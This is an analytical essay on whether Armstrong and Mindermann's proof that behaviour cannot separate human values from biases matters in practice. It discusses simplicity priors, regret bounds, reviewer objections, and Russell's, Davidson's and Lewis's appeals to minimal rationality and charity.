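# Does the impossibility of separating values from biases matter in practice?

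## The impossibility result and the dispute about its weight

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, mostly from their behaviour. People make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which actions express a value and which are slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a one-line proof that observed behaviour, however complete, cannot settle that division by itself. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Researchers disagree about whether anyone who builds or uses an AI system needs to worry about the result.

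### Why infer values from behaviour at all

The obvious alternative is to write the values down. Programmers do this in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a high score. But the score often misses part of what the programmers meant. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained program never finished the course because it earned more points by crashing round in circles. Anca Dragan, whose students at Berkeley did some of the early work, describes in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* how the field moved from hand-written objectives to ones learned from people.

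Behaviour is also plentiful. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that social networks already use a person's past behaviour to select stories and advertisements. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in *Human Compatible* (2019), making it a design principle that behaviour is "the ultimate source of information about human preferences".

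A system can copy what people do, but to outperform them or work in surroundings they never faced, it needs the goal behind their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function (the score for each action in each situation) from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.

### Noise and systematic error

To run the inference backwards, a system needs some account of how values lead to choices. The usual one is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, and err at random. For a choice between tea and coffee the formula is

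P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(tea) − R(coffee))))

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 1, a person who values tea one unit above coffee picks it about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three units about 95%. This is still the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix one β for all the people who give the feedback, which treats every departure from the person's values as uniform noise.

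People's errors have more structure than that. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still get their values wrong. They also built a small simulated town in which a walker heads for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. The walker discounts the future hyperbolically, as people often seem to. It would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. After only three walks, two of which ended in donuts, a model that allowed for temptation leaned modestly towards the view that the walker really preferred the café, with a probability of 0.59. A model without the time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

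*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out an oddity in noisy rationality: a learner who fitted the formula exactly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly and then choose at random. Real people err partly because they cannot estimate those values perfectly. Russell gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who played at least one move against the program AlphaGo that guaranteed a loss, but that does not mean he wanted to lose.

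So the system needs to model human error as well as human values. One might naturally hope that it could learn both together from enough behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann formalize this double inference with a few definitions. A policy π specifies what a person would do in every situation. A reward function R represents the person's values by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p represents the person's reasoning, including biases, and turns a reward function into a policy. Any pair of planner and reward function for which p(R) = π is a decomposition of the policy. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly and can therefore predict everything the person will do.

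Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee each morning. One morning a guest has swapped the sugar and salt jars, and she spoons salt into her cup. Her policy for these two situations is "tea" and "salt". Anyone who knew her would say that she prefers tea to coffee and sugar to salt, and that she reached for the usual jar without looking. That is one decomposition of her policy, and the table lists it with four others that produce exactly the same behaviour.

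| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Tea above coffee, sugar above salt | Picks the better option, but reaches for the usual jar without looking |
| Acts by rote and wants nothing | 0 for everything | Returns "tea" and "salt" for any reward function |
| Wants only to do what she does | 1 for tea and for salt, 0 for coffee and for sugar | Picks the highest score |
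| Wants the opposite and always errs | −1 for tea and for salt, 0 for coffee and for sugar | Picks the lowest score |
| Reversed pair | Coffee above tea, salt above sugar | The ordinary planner with its sign flipped |

The three middle rows are degenerate decompositions, which fit the behaviour but which no one would accept as descriptions of a person. The reading on which she wants only to do what she does looks harmless on a normal morning, since it also implies that she prefers tea. The salt shows the problem with this reading, because if whatever she does is what she wanted, she cannot make a mistake.

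The reversed pair combines the negative planner with the negative reward function. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). When the negative planner is applied to the negative reward function, the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair keeps all the detail of the ordinary reading, including the distinction between successes and slips, but swaps the labels. On this reading, she would have preferred coffee all these years, and the salt was her only correct choice.

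### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann extends far beyond these few rows. It states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Whatever values we assign to the tea drinker, such as loathing hot drinks or caring only about impressing the neighbours, some planner reconciles them with her behaviour. Even complete knowledge of her policy therefore does not rule out any reward function. The theorem also allows readings that nobody would call absurd, such as that she would enjoy coffee more and drinks tea out of habit. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a reading like this and "she wants nothing".

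The same point holds in terms of probability. To learn from behaviour, an observer must know how likely the behaviour would be under each candidate reward function, and that likelihood is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

P(p), the initial plausibility of each way of reasoning, has to come from something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an input a normative assumption, and they compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not, without further premises, imply what ought to be. A general preference for simpler hypotheses is the usual way around results of this kind, but they spend most of their paper arguing that it fails here. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share normative assumptions.

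Acting on the wrong reward function instead of the right one could lose a lot of value, and this loss is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. The proof uses the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, along with the negative of that function. The better a policy does on one, the worse it does on the other, so its two regrets always add up to the whole gap and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. The bound applies to an observer that makes no assumptions about people, which no one proposes to build. It shows how bad total ignorance can be, but it is not an estimate of the typical loss.

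### Ambiguities that more observation removes

Inverse reinforcement learning had well-known ambiguities before this one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classified them and showed that they are mostly manageable.

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour in every environment as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set a system infers. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity. They call it experimental ambiguity when behaviour in one environment fits two reward functions that really differ. If the tea is nearer than the coffee, choosing tea fits both "she likes tea" and "she likes whatever is nearest". Moving the coffee closer than the tea and watching again would distinguish the two. Amin and Singh proved that an observer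 who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function as fully as possible.

Their proof assumes that the person behaves optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, we learn much less from moving the coffee. If she now takes coffee, she may like whatever is nearest, or she may prefer tea but be half asleep. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the policy already specifies what she would do under every arrangement of the kitchen, so there is no further experiment to run. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that a user with a fixed distortion of perception acts exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment.

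Amin and Singh's analysis does include one degenerate reading, that a person is indifferent to everything. Any behaviour is optimal for such a person, so no experiment can rule this reading out. Amin and Singh therefore define success so that an algorithm doesn't have to recognise such a person. This choice is sensible, but it is also a small assumption about people that doesn't come from observation.

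### The two positions

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, reports repeated trouble explaining what the theorem implies, and insists that it is relevant but does not justify radical scepticism. People who accept both points can still disagree widely about how much the theorem matters.

One side holds that the theorem leaves open only absurd readings, which ordinary assumptions about people rule out. On this view, language models already contain those assumptions because they have absorbed enormous amounts of human writing. Russell has made roughly this objection to the theorem's practical weight. Armstrong has made it in part, and his later post *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* argues that such models can supply the missing assumptions.

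The other side grants that no competent system will decide that the tea drinker wants nothing. It is concerned with the ambiguity that remains after the ordinary assumptions are applied. It expects to find this ambiguity in contested cases, where some informed people call a behaviour a mistake and others call it an expression of value. A smoker who has never tried to quit might be one such case. On this view, a powerful AI system that acts on people's behalf will have to choose between these interpretations, and contested cases are where its reading of people matters most.

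### Three tests of practical weight

The two sides can end up arguing about different questions because "matters in practice" can mean several things. The example of a household assistant that does the tea drinker's shopping shows the differences between these meanings.

The action test is whether the assistant would act differently under one decomposition than under another. If it only predicts her next order or repeats her last one, it would not, because every row of the table predicts the same behaviour. Differences of units don't change what it does either. The rows lead to different actions once the assistant tries to improve on what she does. On the ordinary reading, it buys tea and puts the sugar back in its place. If she wants only to do what she does, it buys tea and leaves the salt where it is. On either of the last two readings, it buys coffee, and if she wants nothing, any basket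 is as good as any other. The ambiguity matters wherever a system departs from the person's own behaviour, which is why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair".

The cost test asks how much the person loses if the assistant picks the wrong reading. A box of unwanted coffee is a small loss, and she would complain. The smoker could lose more from either mistake, because an assistant might keep supplying cigarettes to someone who badly wants to quit, or withhold them from someone who has weighed the risk and accepted it.

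The remedy test is whether ordinary data or knowledge would fail to settle the matter. Collecting more passive records will not settle it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds generate the same archive of behaviour but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive grows. The paper also lists things that can help, including interventions, justified restrictions on which worlds are possible, and direct, reliable declarations of preference.

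So the assistant could simply ask her. But her answer is also behaviour, and some planner will always explain it as politeness or habit, so treating it as reliable requires a normative assumption. Nobody would hesitate to make that assumption about tea. Brain measurements don't remove the need for one either. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) shows that they can separate models of decision-making that choices alone cannot, but that no data of either kind identify the welfare criterion, the standard by which one outcome counts as better for the person than another. The remedy test therefore has to count common knowledge about people, as well as data, as an ordinary remedy. An ambiguity survives the test only if such knowledge cannot resolve it.

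The case of the swapped jars passes the action test because the assistant would behave differently. It fails the other two because the loss is one cup of tea and a single question settles the matter. The second side is right only if some cases pass all three tests.

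## What the proofs show about simplicity

Theorem 1 shows that an assistant that assumes nothing about the tea drinker cannot rule out any reward function. A proof about faulty reward signals quantifies how badly such an assistant could do. Armstrong and Mindermann also make a bolder claim, that a general preference for simple explanations would not help. They support it with two short proofs and a conjecture, and most of the serious disagreement is about the conjecture.

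### The half-maximal regret bound

The proof about faulty signals is Theorem 11 of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a household robot gets a full reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, whatever the true reward is. A corruption function turns true rewards into readings, and the robot sees only the readings. It does badly by staying in the shower if the shower reading is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reading might be the false one.

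The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the robot cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. For every world with true reward function R, there is then a possible world where the true reward function is 1 − R and corruption makes the readings exactly the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps.

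Suppose the assistant buys one hot drink a day for ten days. In one world tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and in the other the values are swapped. If it buys tea on seven days, it loses 3 in the first world and 7 in the second. The two losses add up to 10 for any mix, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 5. Splitting the days evenly limits the loss to 5, which is half the worst possible loss of 10 from buying the wrong drink every day.

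In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner takes the place of the corruption function and the person's behaviour takes the place of the readings. Write V for the total reward that a policy can expect from a state s onwards, and V* for the most that any policy could expect. The regret of the system's policy π under R is

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

and the bound is

max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

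The left side is the worst loss possible under the system's own policy, and the right side is half the worst loss possible under any policy.

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since the readings carry no information about the true reward if every corruption is possible. They take this as a reason to state which corruptions one considers possible. But some such assumptions barely help. In another of their examples, at most two places give false readings, and the robot can go anywhere and stay there. With ten risky places, the robot can still lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. This holds even for a robot that reasons about which readings are likely to be false, because it can't work out from what it sees where the false ones are.

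The proof needs only one reward function and its reverse, so an assistant could rule out almost every other reward function and still face a large worst-case loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem, which requires only that the set of possible reward functions be rich enough. In its simplest illustration, a system alternates between two states and loses half the attainable value, whichever state matters. A preference for simplicity can therefore reduce the worst-case loss only if it separates a reward function from its reverse.

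### Measuring simplicity

Other fields have similar impossibility results, and people have found ways to work despite them. For example, we expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8 because the rule behind it is simpler than the infinitely many other formulas that fit those four numbers but give a different fifth. A simplicity prior formalizes this preference by giving more initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

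Armstrong and Mindermann measure description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A list of a thousand orders for tea has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a list of a thousand random orders needs a program about as long as the list itself. In the usual version of the prior, a hypothesis of complexity K starts with a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the probability.

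The length of a program depends on the programming language. A pair's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The sensible pair is the planner and reward function that people who know the tea drinker would accept. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for that pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Simplicity would then select the sensible pair, but only because the designer built the answer into the language.

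There is no settled general definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann use a condition that fits their problem. They start from six basic operations.

| Operation | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| f₁ | Attaches the zero reward function to a planner |
| f₂ | Attaches the greedy planner, which picks the highest immediate score, to a reward function |
| f₃ | Applies a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy |
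| f₄ | Flips the sign of both the planner and the reward function |
| f₅ | Turns a policy into the planner that always returns that policy |
| f₆ | Turns a policy into the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else |

Each of these takes a line or two of code in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares each score with the best so far.

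Chaining the operations turns any pair that fits a policy into a degenerate one. To get "acts by rote and wants nothing", run the pair to obtain the policy (f₃), build the planner that always returns it (f₅), and attach the zero reward (f₁). Similar chains give "wants only to do what she does" and "wants the opposite and always errs". A fourth transformation is f₄ alone, which gives the reversed pair. A language is c-reasonable if none of these four transformations, F₁ to F₄, ever adds more than c bits to the shortest program:

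max over (p, R) and i of [K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R)] ≤ c

This rules out the rigged language, where the sensible pair takes one symbol and its negation takes a huge program.

### Propositions 7 and 8

Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the policy. Suppose that the shortest program for any pair that fits the tea drinker's behaviour has 1,000,000 bits, and that c is 200. A new program can run that one to get her policy, then return the policy for any reward function. The new program describes a woman who wants nothing, and it has at most 1,000,200 bits. The same construction works for the other two degenerate pairs, and it adds at most c bits however complicated she is.

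Proposition 8 compares the sensible pair (p, R) with its negation (−p, −R), which reverses all the agent's values. Flipping both signs turns either pair into the other and takes at most c bits, so the shortest description of one pair can't be more than c bits longer than that of the other.

Both proofs are correct, and both are short because the definition of a c-reasonable language already assumes most of what they need. They matter only if c is small, and the paper gives no value for c. I don't think this is a serious problem for the sign flip, since a language in which a minus sign is hard to write would be unusual.

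Proposition 8 is the more troubling of the two. Two extra bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs by naming them, but the negation of the sensible pair is harder to dismiss by its form because it has just as much structure. It is also the kind of opposite that produces the regret bound.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't get rid of the problem. The program for "wants only to do what she does" is short but slow, because the greedy planner has to run her whole policy once for every available action to find the highest-scoring one. A measure that also counts running time might therefore penalise it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. They point out that "acts by rote and wants nothing" is unaffected, because it runs the policy only once. For the other two explanations, they sketch a planner that can read the reward function's code, find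 the policy inside it, and run the policy directly.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows hybrids, such as one that describes a woman as acting by rote on weekdays and, at weekends, wanting only to do what she does. The paper covers the obvious measures but does not prove that every possible one fails.

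### What a few bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity cannot distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, but this is stronger than what they proved. Two pairs of "comparable" complexity can differ by up to c bits, and under a 2^−K prior a difference of c bits makes the simpler pair 2^c times as probable. A simplicity prior might therefore strongly favour one pair. In ordinary text, for example, a character takes eight bits, so two extra minus signs could add sixteen bits and make the pair without them 65,536 times as probable.

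That side would not necessarily be the right one. Negating the negated pair gives back the sensible pair, so the proposition is symmetrical between the two. Which one has the shorter program can depend on conventions that have nothing to do with the person. Economists usually describe an agent as maximising utility, while control engineers often describe a controller as minimising cost. In a language where the built-in operation is picking the lowest number, the shortest description of the tea drinker might score coffee and salt highly and have her pick the option with the lowest score. A system that took those scores for her values and maximised them would give her coffee instead of tea.

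In most uses of a simplicity prior, a bad start doesn't matter for long. Suppose one theory begins at a disadvantage of 1,024 to 1 but predicts every observation with certainty, while its rival gives each observation a probability of one half. Ten observations wipe out the disadvantage. In general, new data D change the odds between hypotheses A and B according to Bayes' rule:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

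The first factor on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. The sensible pair and its negation produce the same policy, so they give the same probability to everything the tea drinker will ever do, and this factor is always 1. If the odds start at 1,024 to 1, they are still 1,024 to 1 after forty years of observation. The prior alone determines the final odds, so more data can't remove the effect of any arbitrary feature of the prior.

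Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories. This doesn't matter to physicists, because the angel theory makes equally good predictions and would work just as well for steering a spacecraft. But two accounts of a person's values that agree on all predictions can call for very different actions. A reader's reply to the post gives the example of an AI system with two theories of what a man wants, each of which fits everything he does when combined with a suitable model of his errors. The system might conclude that he drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and help him drink less. Or it might conclude that he really wants heroin and is making a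 mistake by never trying it, since if he did try it he would act like someone who wanted it.

### The step without a proof

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity, but it does not rule out that the sensible pair is there too. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all, the prior would favour it, perhaps heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann think that it is well above the minimum, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and say that their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. They note that properly defining the sensible pair would come close to solving the whole problem.

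The first argument is that human error is much more complicated than it feels. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement. Anchoring is easy to recognise as a bias, but a sensible pair of values and biases has to specify its size in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine and how susceptible this particular person is. The degenerate pairs need none of this, because each treats the person as erring either never or always. People find it easy to judge one another's mistakes, but they also find it easy to recognise a face, and programmers took decades to get a computer to do that.

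They next argue that a complicated pair doesn't follow automatically from the behaviour. Even someone who knew the whole policy would still have to decide what counts as a mistake, and people decide this differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which a common pattern of choices violates a standard axiom of rationality. Their participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. On this view, a sensible pair depends partly on who is judging, as well as on the person being judged.

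The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a rule for inferring values from behaviour, and none has won general acceptance. The best-known attempt, the theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they want, so it cannot describe someone who tries to do something and fails.

A later post, Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, reduces this to one claim, that a person's values and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, even the complete policy. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates the claim with an auction. A bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions 60 or 0 at random, which raises or lowers the bid by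 €10, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The bids are €50 for sweet after 60, €30 for sweet after 0, €40 for sour after 60 and €20 for sour after 0. At least six interpretations of the bidder's values and biases produce exactly these bids.

| What the bidder values | Biases |
| --- | --- |
| Milk chocolate | Anchoring |
| Milk chocolate, and naming numbers close to ones just heard | None |
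| Dark chocolate | Anchoring, and a €10 shift from the pleasant or unpleasant word |
| Dark chocolate, and naming numbers close to ones just heard | The €10 shift from the word |
| Dark chocolate, and eating things with pleasant descriptions | Anchoring |
| Dark chocolate, eating things with pleasant descriptions, and naming numbers close to ones just heard | None |

Choosing one of the six readings takes log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information that the bids do not provide. In four of the six, the bidder prefers dark chocolate, so a system that bought a present based on these bids could easily get it wrong.

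One might try to test whether the bidder is rational or biased by letting them choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. A rational bidder who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose 0 and bid less, while one who is merely prone to anchoring might choose the price they already had in mind. But if the bidder chooses that price, we can still call them rational by adding another desire, to name their real valuation when asked. Armstrong replies that this looks like a desperate excuse only because we already know what people tend to want, and that an AI system given only the behaviour would not have that information.

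I find the auction convincing about the missing bits, but much less convincing about the conjecture. It shows that the bids are compatible with several readings, which Theorem 1 already guaranteed, but not that the true reading has a longer program than the others. The post's further claim that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation relies on a step that the earlier paper left unproved. Armstrong likewise said in a short talk in July 2020 that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational, fully anti-rational or without preferences. Proposition 7 supports only the weaker statement that these explanations are within c bits of the simplest.

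### What the reviewers doubted

The NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper read an earlier draft, which had different theorem numbers and a more formal version of the disputed step. One reviewer wrote that the regret bound was not new, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it and transferring it to human preferences took little work. The reviewer advised playing down the bound and emphasising the argument about simplicity, which he or she called novel and important.

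The same reviewer had doubts about the constants. The draft assumed that describing the policy together with the facts about bias took over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, where C was a constant that had to satisfy several inequalities. The reviewer thought that the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work and that the assumption was unjustified. A large C would also make the result about degenerate pairs unimpressive, because the number of pairs that counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with C. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted their explanation of why the facts about bias are complex and raised the paper's score, but did not change the verdict on novelty.

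The published version has no such inequality and presents the step as a conjecture, which is more honest. But the complaint about size also applies to c. Without an upper limit on c, a very large number of pairs could be "within c bits of the minimum".

Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human irrationality without testing any humans. This doesn't affect the two propositions, which hold for any policy, human or not, but it does matter for Conjecture 9, which is a claim about people supported by other researchers' findings on bias and disagreement. The same reviewer remarked that existing methods perform well enough in practice without recovering the true reward function. That is fair where the aim is to copy a skilled performer, but it doesn't address a system meant to correct the performer's mistakes. The remaining reviewer praised the paper's quality, originality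 and significance.

### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

Critics of the conjecture have suggested that the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour may do so using their actual values and biases, and none of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. The tea drinker behaves as she does because she likes tea and reaches for the usual jar without looking. If the shortest program for her behaviour represents that taste and that habit separately, then the sensible pair is the simplest one.

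Proposition 7 would still be true. The degenerate pairs would now contain the sensible pair, because "return her policy for any reward function" requires a way to produce her policy, and the shortest way would use her values. If the sensible pair took 1,000,000 bits, the degenerate pair in which she wants nothing might take 1,000,050. That would be within c bits of the minimum, as the proposition requires, but the prior would still favour the sensible pair by 2^50 to 1, about a thousand trillion to 1.

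There is little support for Conjecture 9. Human error is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the conjecture depends on how complex the sensible pair is compared with the shortest program for that behaviour. People have long failed to find a rule that leads from behaviour to values, but this is weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

The information argument is the best of the three, and a standard identity about Kolmogorov complexity shows exactly where it is incomplete. Let b stand for all the facts about when and how badly the person errs. The sensible pair determines both the policy and b, so, up to a small constant,

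K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) ≈ K(π) + K(b | π*)

π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the extra information needed to get the facts about bias from that program. A compressed file that unpacks into two pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into the first alone, unless the first picture determines the second. The conjecture is true if the last term is large, but false if π* already separates values from biases, because the term is then close to zero. Anyone who says that values and biases contain more information than behaviour is assuming that the term is large, which the critics dispute.

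I still think the conjecture is more likely true than false, for a reason the paper hardly uses. The shortest program for a human being would more plausibly have many parts that each hold some of the values and do some of the planning, and there is little reason to expect one part for values and another for planning. Someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should try to improve on. Even the critics expect something like this when they discuss the possibility.

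Looking inside the person does not remove the need for that decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would settle which motive she had, provided that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" really meant that, but brains have no such labels. In his talk, Armstrong shows a diagram of an agent with the boxes for knowledge and preferences swapped, and it fits the agent just as well.

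The critics also argue that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. Degenerate pairs are possible here too. The universe might begin with nothing and have a single law that produces precisely this history, or the initial condition might be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. The program for each pair is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the history. If this means simplicity can't be trusted to find a person's values, it apparently can't be trusted to find the laws of nature either, which few people believe.

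Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, so the usual reply about the angels is incomplete. That reply is that physicists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate pair that fits the whole history predicts it perfectly. But a law that merely lists what happened would imply that nothing would have changed if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. For such questions, a degenerate split is as harmful in physics as in value learning.

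A better reply is that the history of the universe contains countless cases of the same laws acting on different conditions. We can drop a ball from one metre and then from two, and see what stays the same. With a person, we see only one planner acting on one reward function. Nobody has ever watched the tea drinker's habits of reasoning at work on someone else's values, so there is nothing to compare. I think the analogy with physics fails because of this difference, but the critics' case against the conjecture doesn't depend on the analogy.

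Proposition 8 also withstands its critics' objection. They argue that every theory has a doubly negated twin, so if twins made simplicity useless as a guide here, they would make it useless everywhere. Elsewhere, though, a theory and its twin give the same answers, so no one has to choose between them. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be at most c bits more complex. That difference would depend on the choice of programming language, and no observation of the person could confirm it.

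Even without degenerate pairs, there is another reason to be cautious about relying on simplicity. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and gives it where others can see. He may care but also be forgetful, short of money and bad at choosing charities, or he may just want people to think he cares. The second explanation is shorter, and some people would accept it for that reason. Others have known donors like this and believe the longer one. A simplicity prior would favor the shorter explanation, by a margin that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the man's forgetfulness, lack of money and poor choice of charities.

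## Whether ordinary assumptions about people are enough

People work out what others want by starting with assumptions, not by searching for the shortest program. They assume that someone who walks into a bakery probably wants bread, and that someone who yelps and drops a hot pan did not want to hold it. Armstrong and Mindermann do not object to such assumptions. The dispute is over whether the ones everyone already makes are enough.

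### Minimal rationality

Russell made this case in a podcast interview in October 2019, with the chess champion Garry Kasparov as his example. Kasparov smiled and shook his fists when he won, and was angry with himself when he lost. It is logically possible that he wanted to lose every game but reasoned so badly that he kept playing the best moves he could find. His joy at winning would then be another error, a failed attempt to look unhappy. Russell objects that this explanation makes the word "preference" meaningless. Nobody would say that a player who resigned every time he could checkmate in one move wanted to win, and by the same standard, a player who always takes the easy checkmate does not want to lose.

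An observer can therefore start with easy decisions and then move on to hard ones. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. This inference relies on what Russell calls minimal rationality, the assumption that where the choice is obvious, "people will generally tend to make the obvious choice". The assumption doesn't cover a difficult position in Go, like the one in which Lee Sedol was defeated, because the right move isn't obvious.

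Unlike a simplicity prior, this single assumption reliably separates the tea drinker's ordinary reading from the reversed pair, because the reversed planner picks the worse option exactly where choosing well is easiest. If she loathed hot drinks, she would be getting an easy decision wrong every morning. The assumption also rules out most of the pairs behind Theorem 1.

However, two of the degenerate readings are still possible. If she wants nothing, no option is better than any other, so there is no obvious choice for her to miss. She also never misses one if all she wants is to do what she does. To rule out both readings, an observer also has to assume that people want something and that they sometimes make mistakes.

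Which choices are obvious also depends on what the person values. The $1,000 bill is the obvious choice only for someone who likes money more than coal. So for each candidate reward function, an observer has to work out which decisions would be easy for a person with those values, and check whether this person got them right. The observer also has to know which options the person had in mind. Russell himself points out that he could have started trading stocks on his phone during the interview. An observer can't infer anything about his preferences from the fact that he didn't, because he had agreed to do the podcast and was only thinking about what to say next.

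Russell does not claim that minimal rationality settles everything. He grants that there may be cases of "genuine ambiguity about what's driving human behavior", but the possibility of a backwards Kasparov doesn't worry him. He describes his difference with Armstrong as perhaps a matter of emphasis.

### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

Russell traces the backwards Kasparov to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote about radical interpretation, which means working out what a stranger believes and means with no prior knowledge of the stranger's language or mind. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. In a passage quoted on a Lander University web page (2005), he describes it as a policy of making other people's speech and behaviour intelligible, which requires seeing them as "more or less rational creatures" living in a world much like our own. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain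 in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that he later divided the principle in two. The interpreter should assume that, by the interpreter's own standards, the speaker's beliefs are largely true and the speaker is largely rational. The philosopher Piers Rawling notes that this leaves much open, including what proportion of the beliefs must be true and what counts as rationality.

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) came closer to the problem of inferring values. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charges of his particles and how he would move in different circumstances. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis offers six principles for doing so, two of which bear directly on desires.

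Lewis's Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. His Principle of Charity is that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. Lewis anticipates the complaint that this is only our opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also allows for Karl's history, which may include misleading evidence or an upbringing that taught him to like raw eel.

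The two principles work well in the tea drinker's case. Rationalization alone would let an interpreter conclude that she wants only to do what she does, since that would give her a good reason to put salt in her tea. Charity counts against this reading, because hardly anyone wants salty tea. Once the interpreter takes into account that a guest had swapped the jars, both principles support the ordinary reading that she wanted sugar and thought she was taking it.

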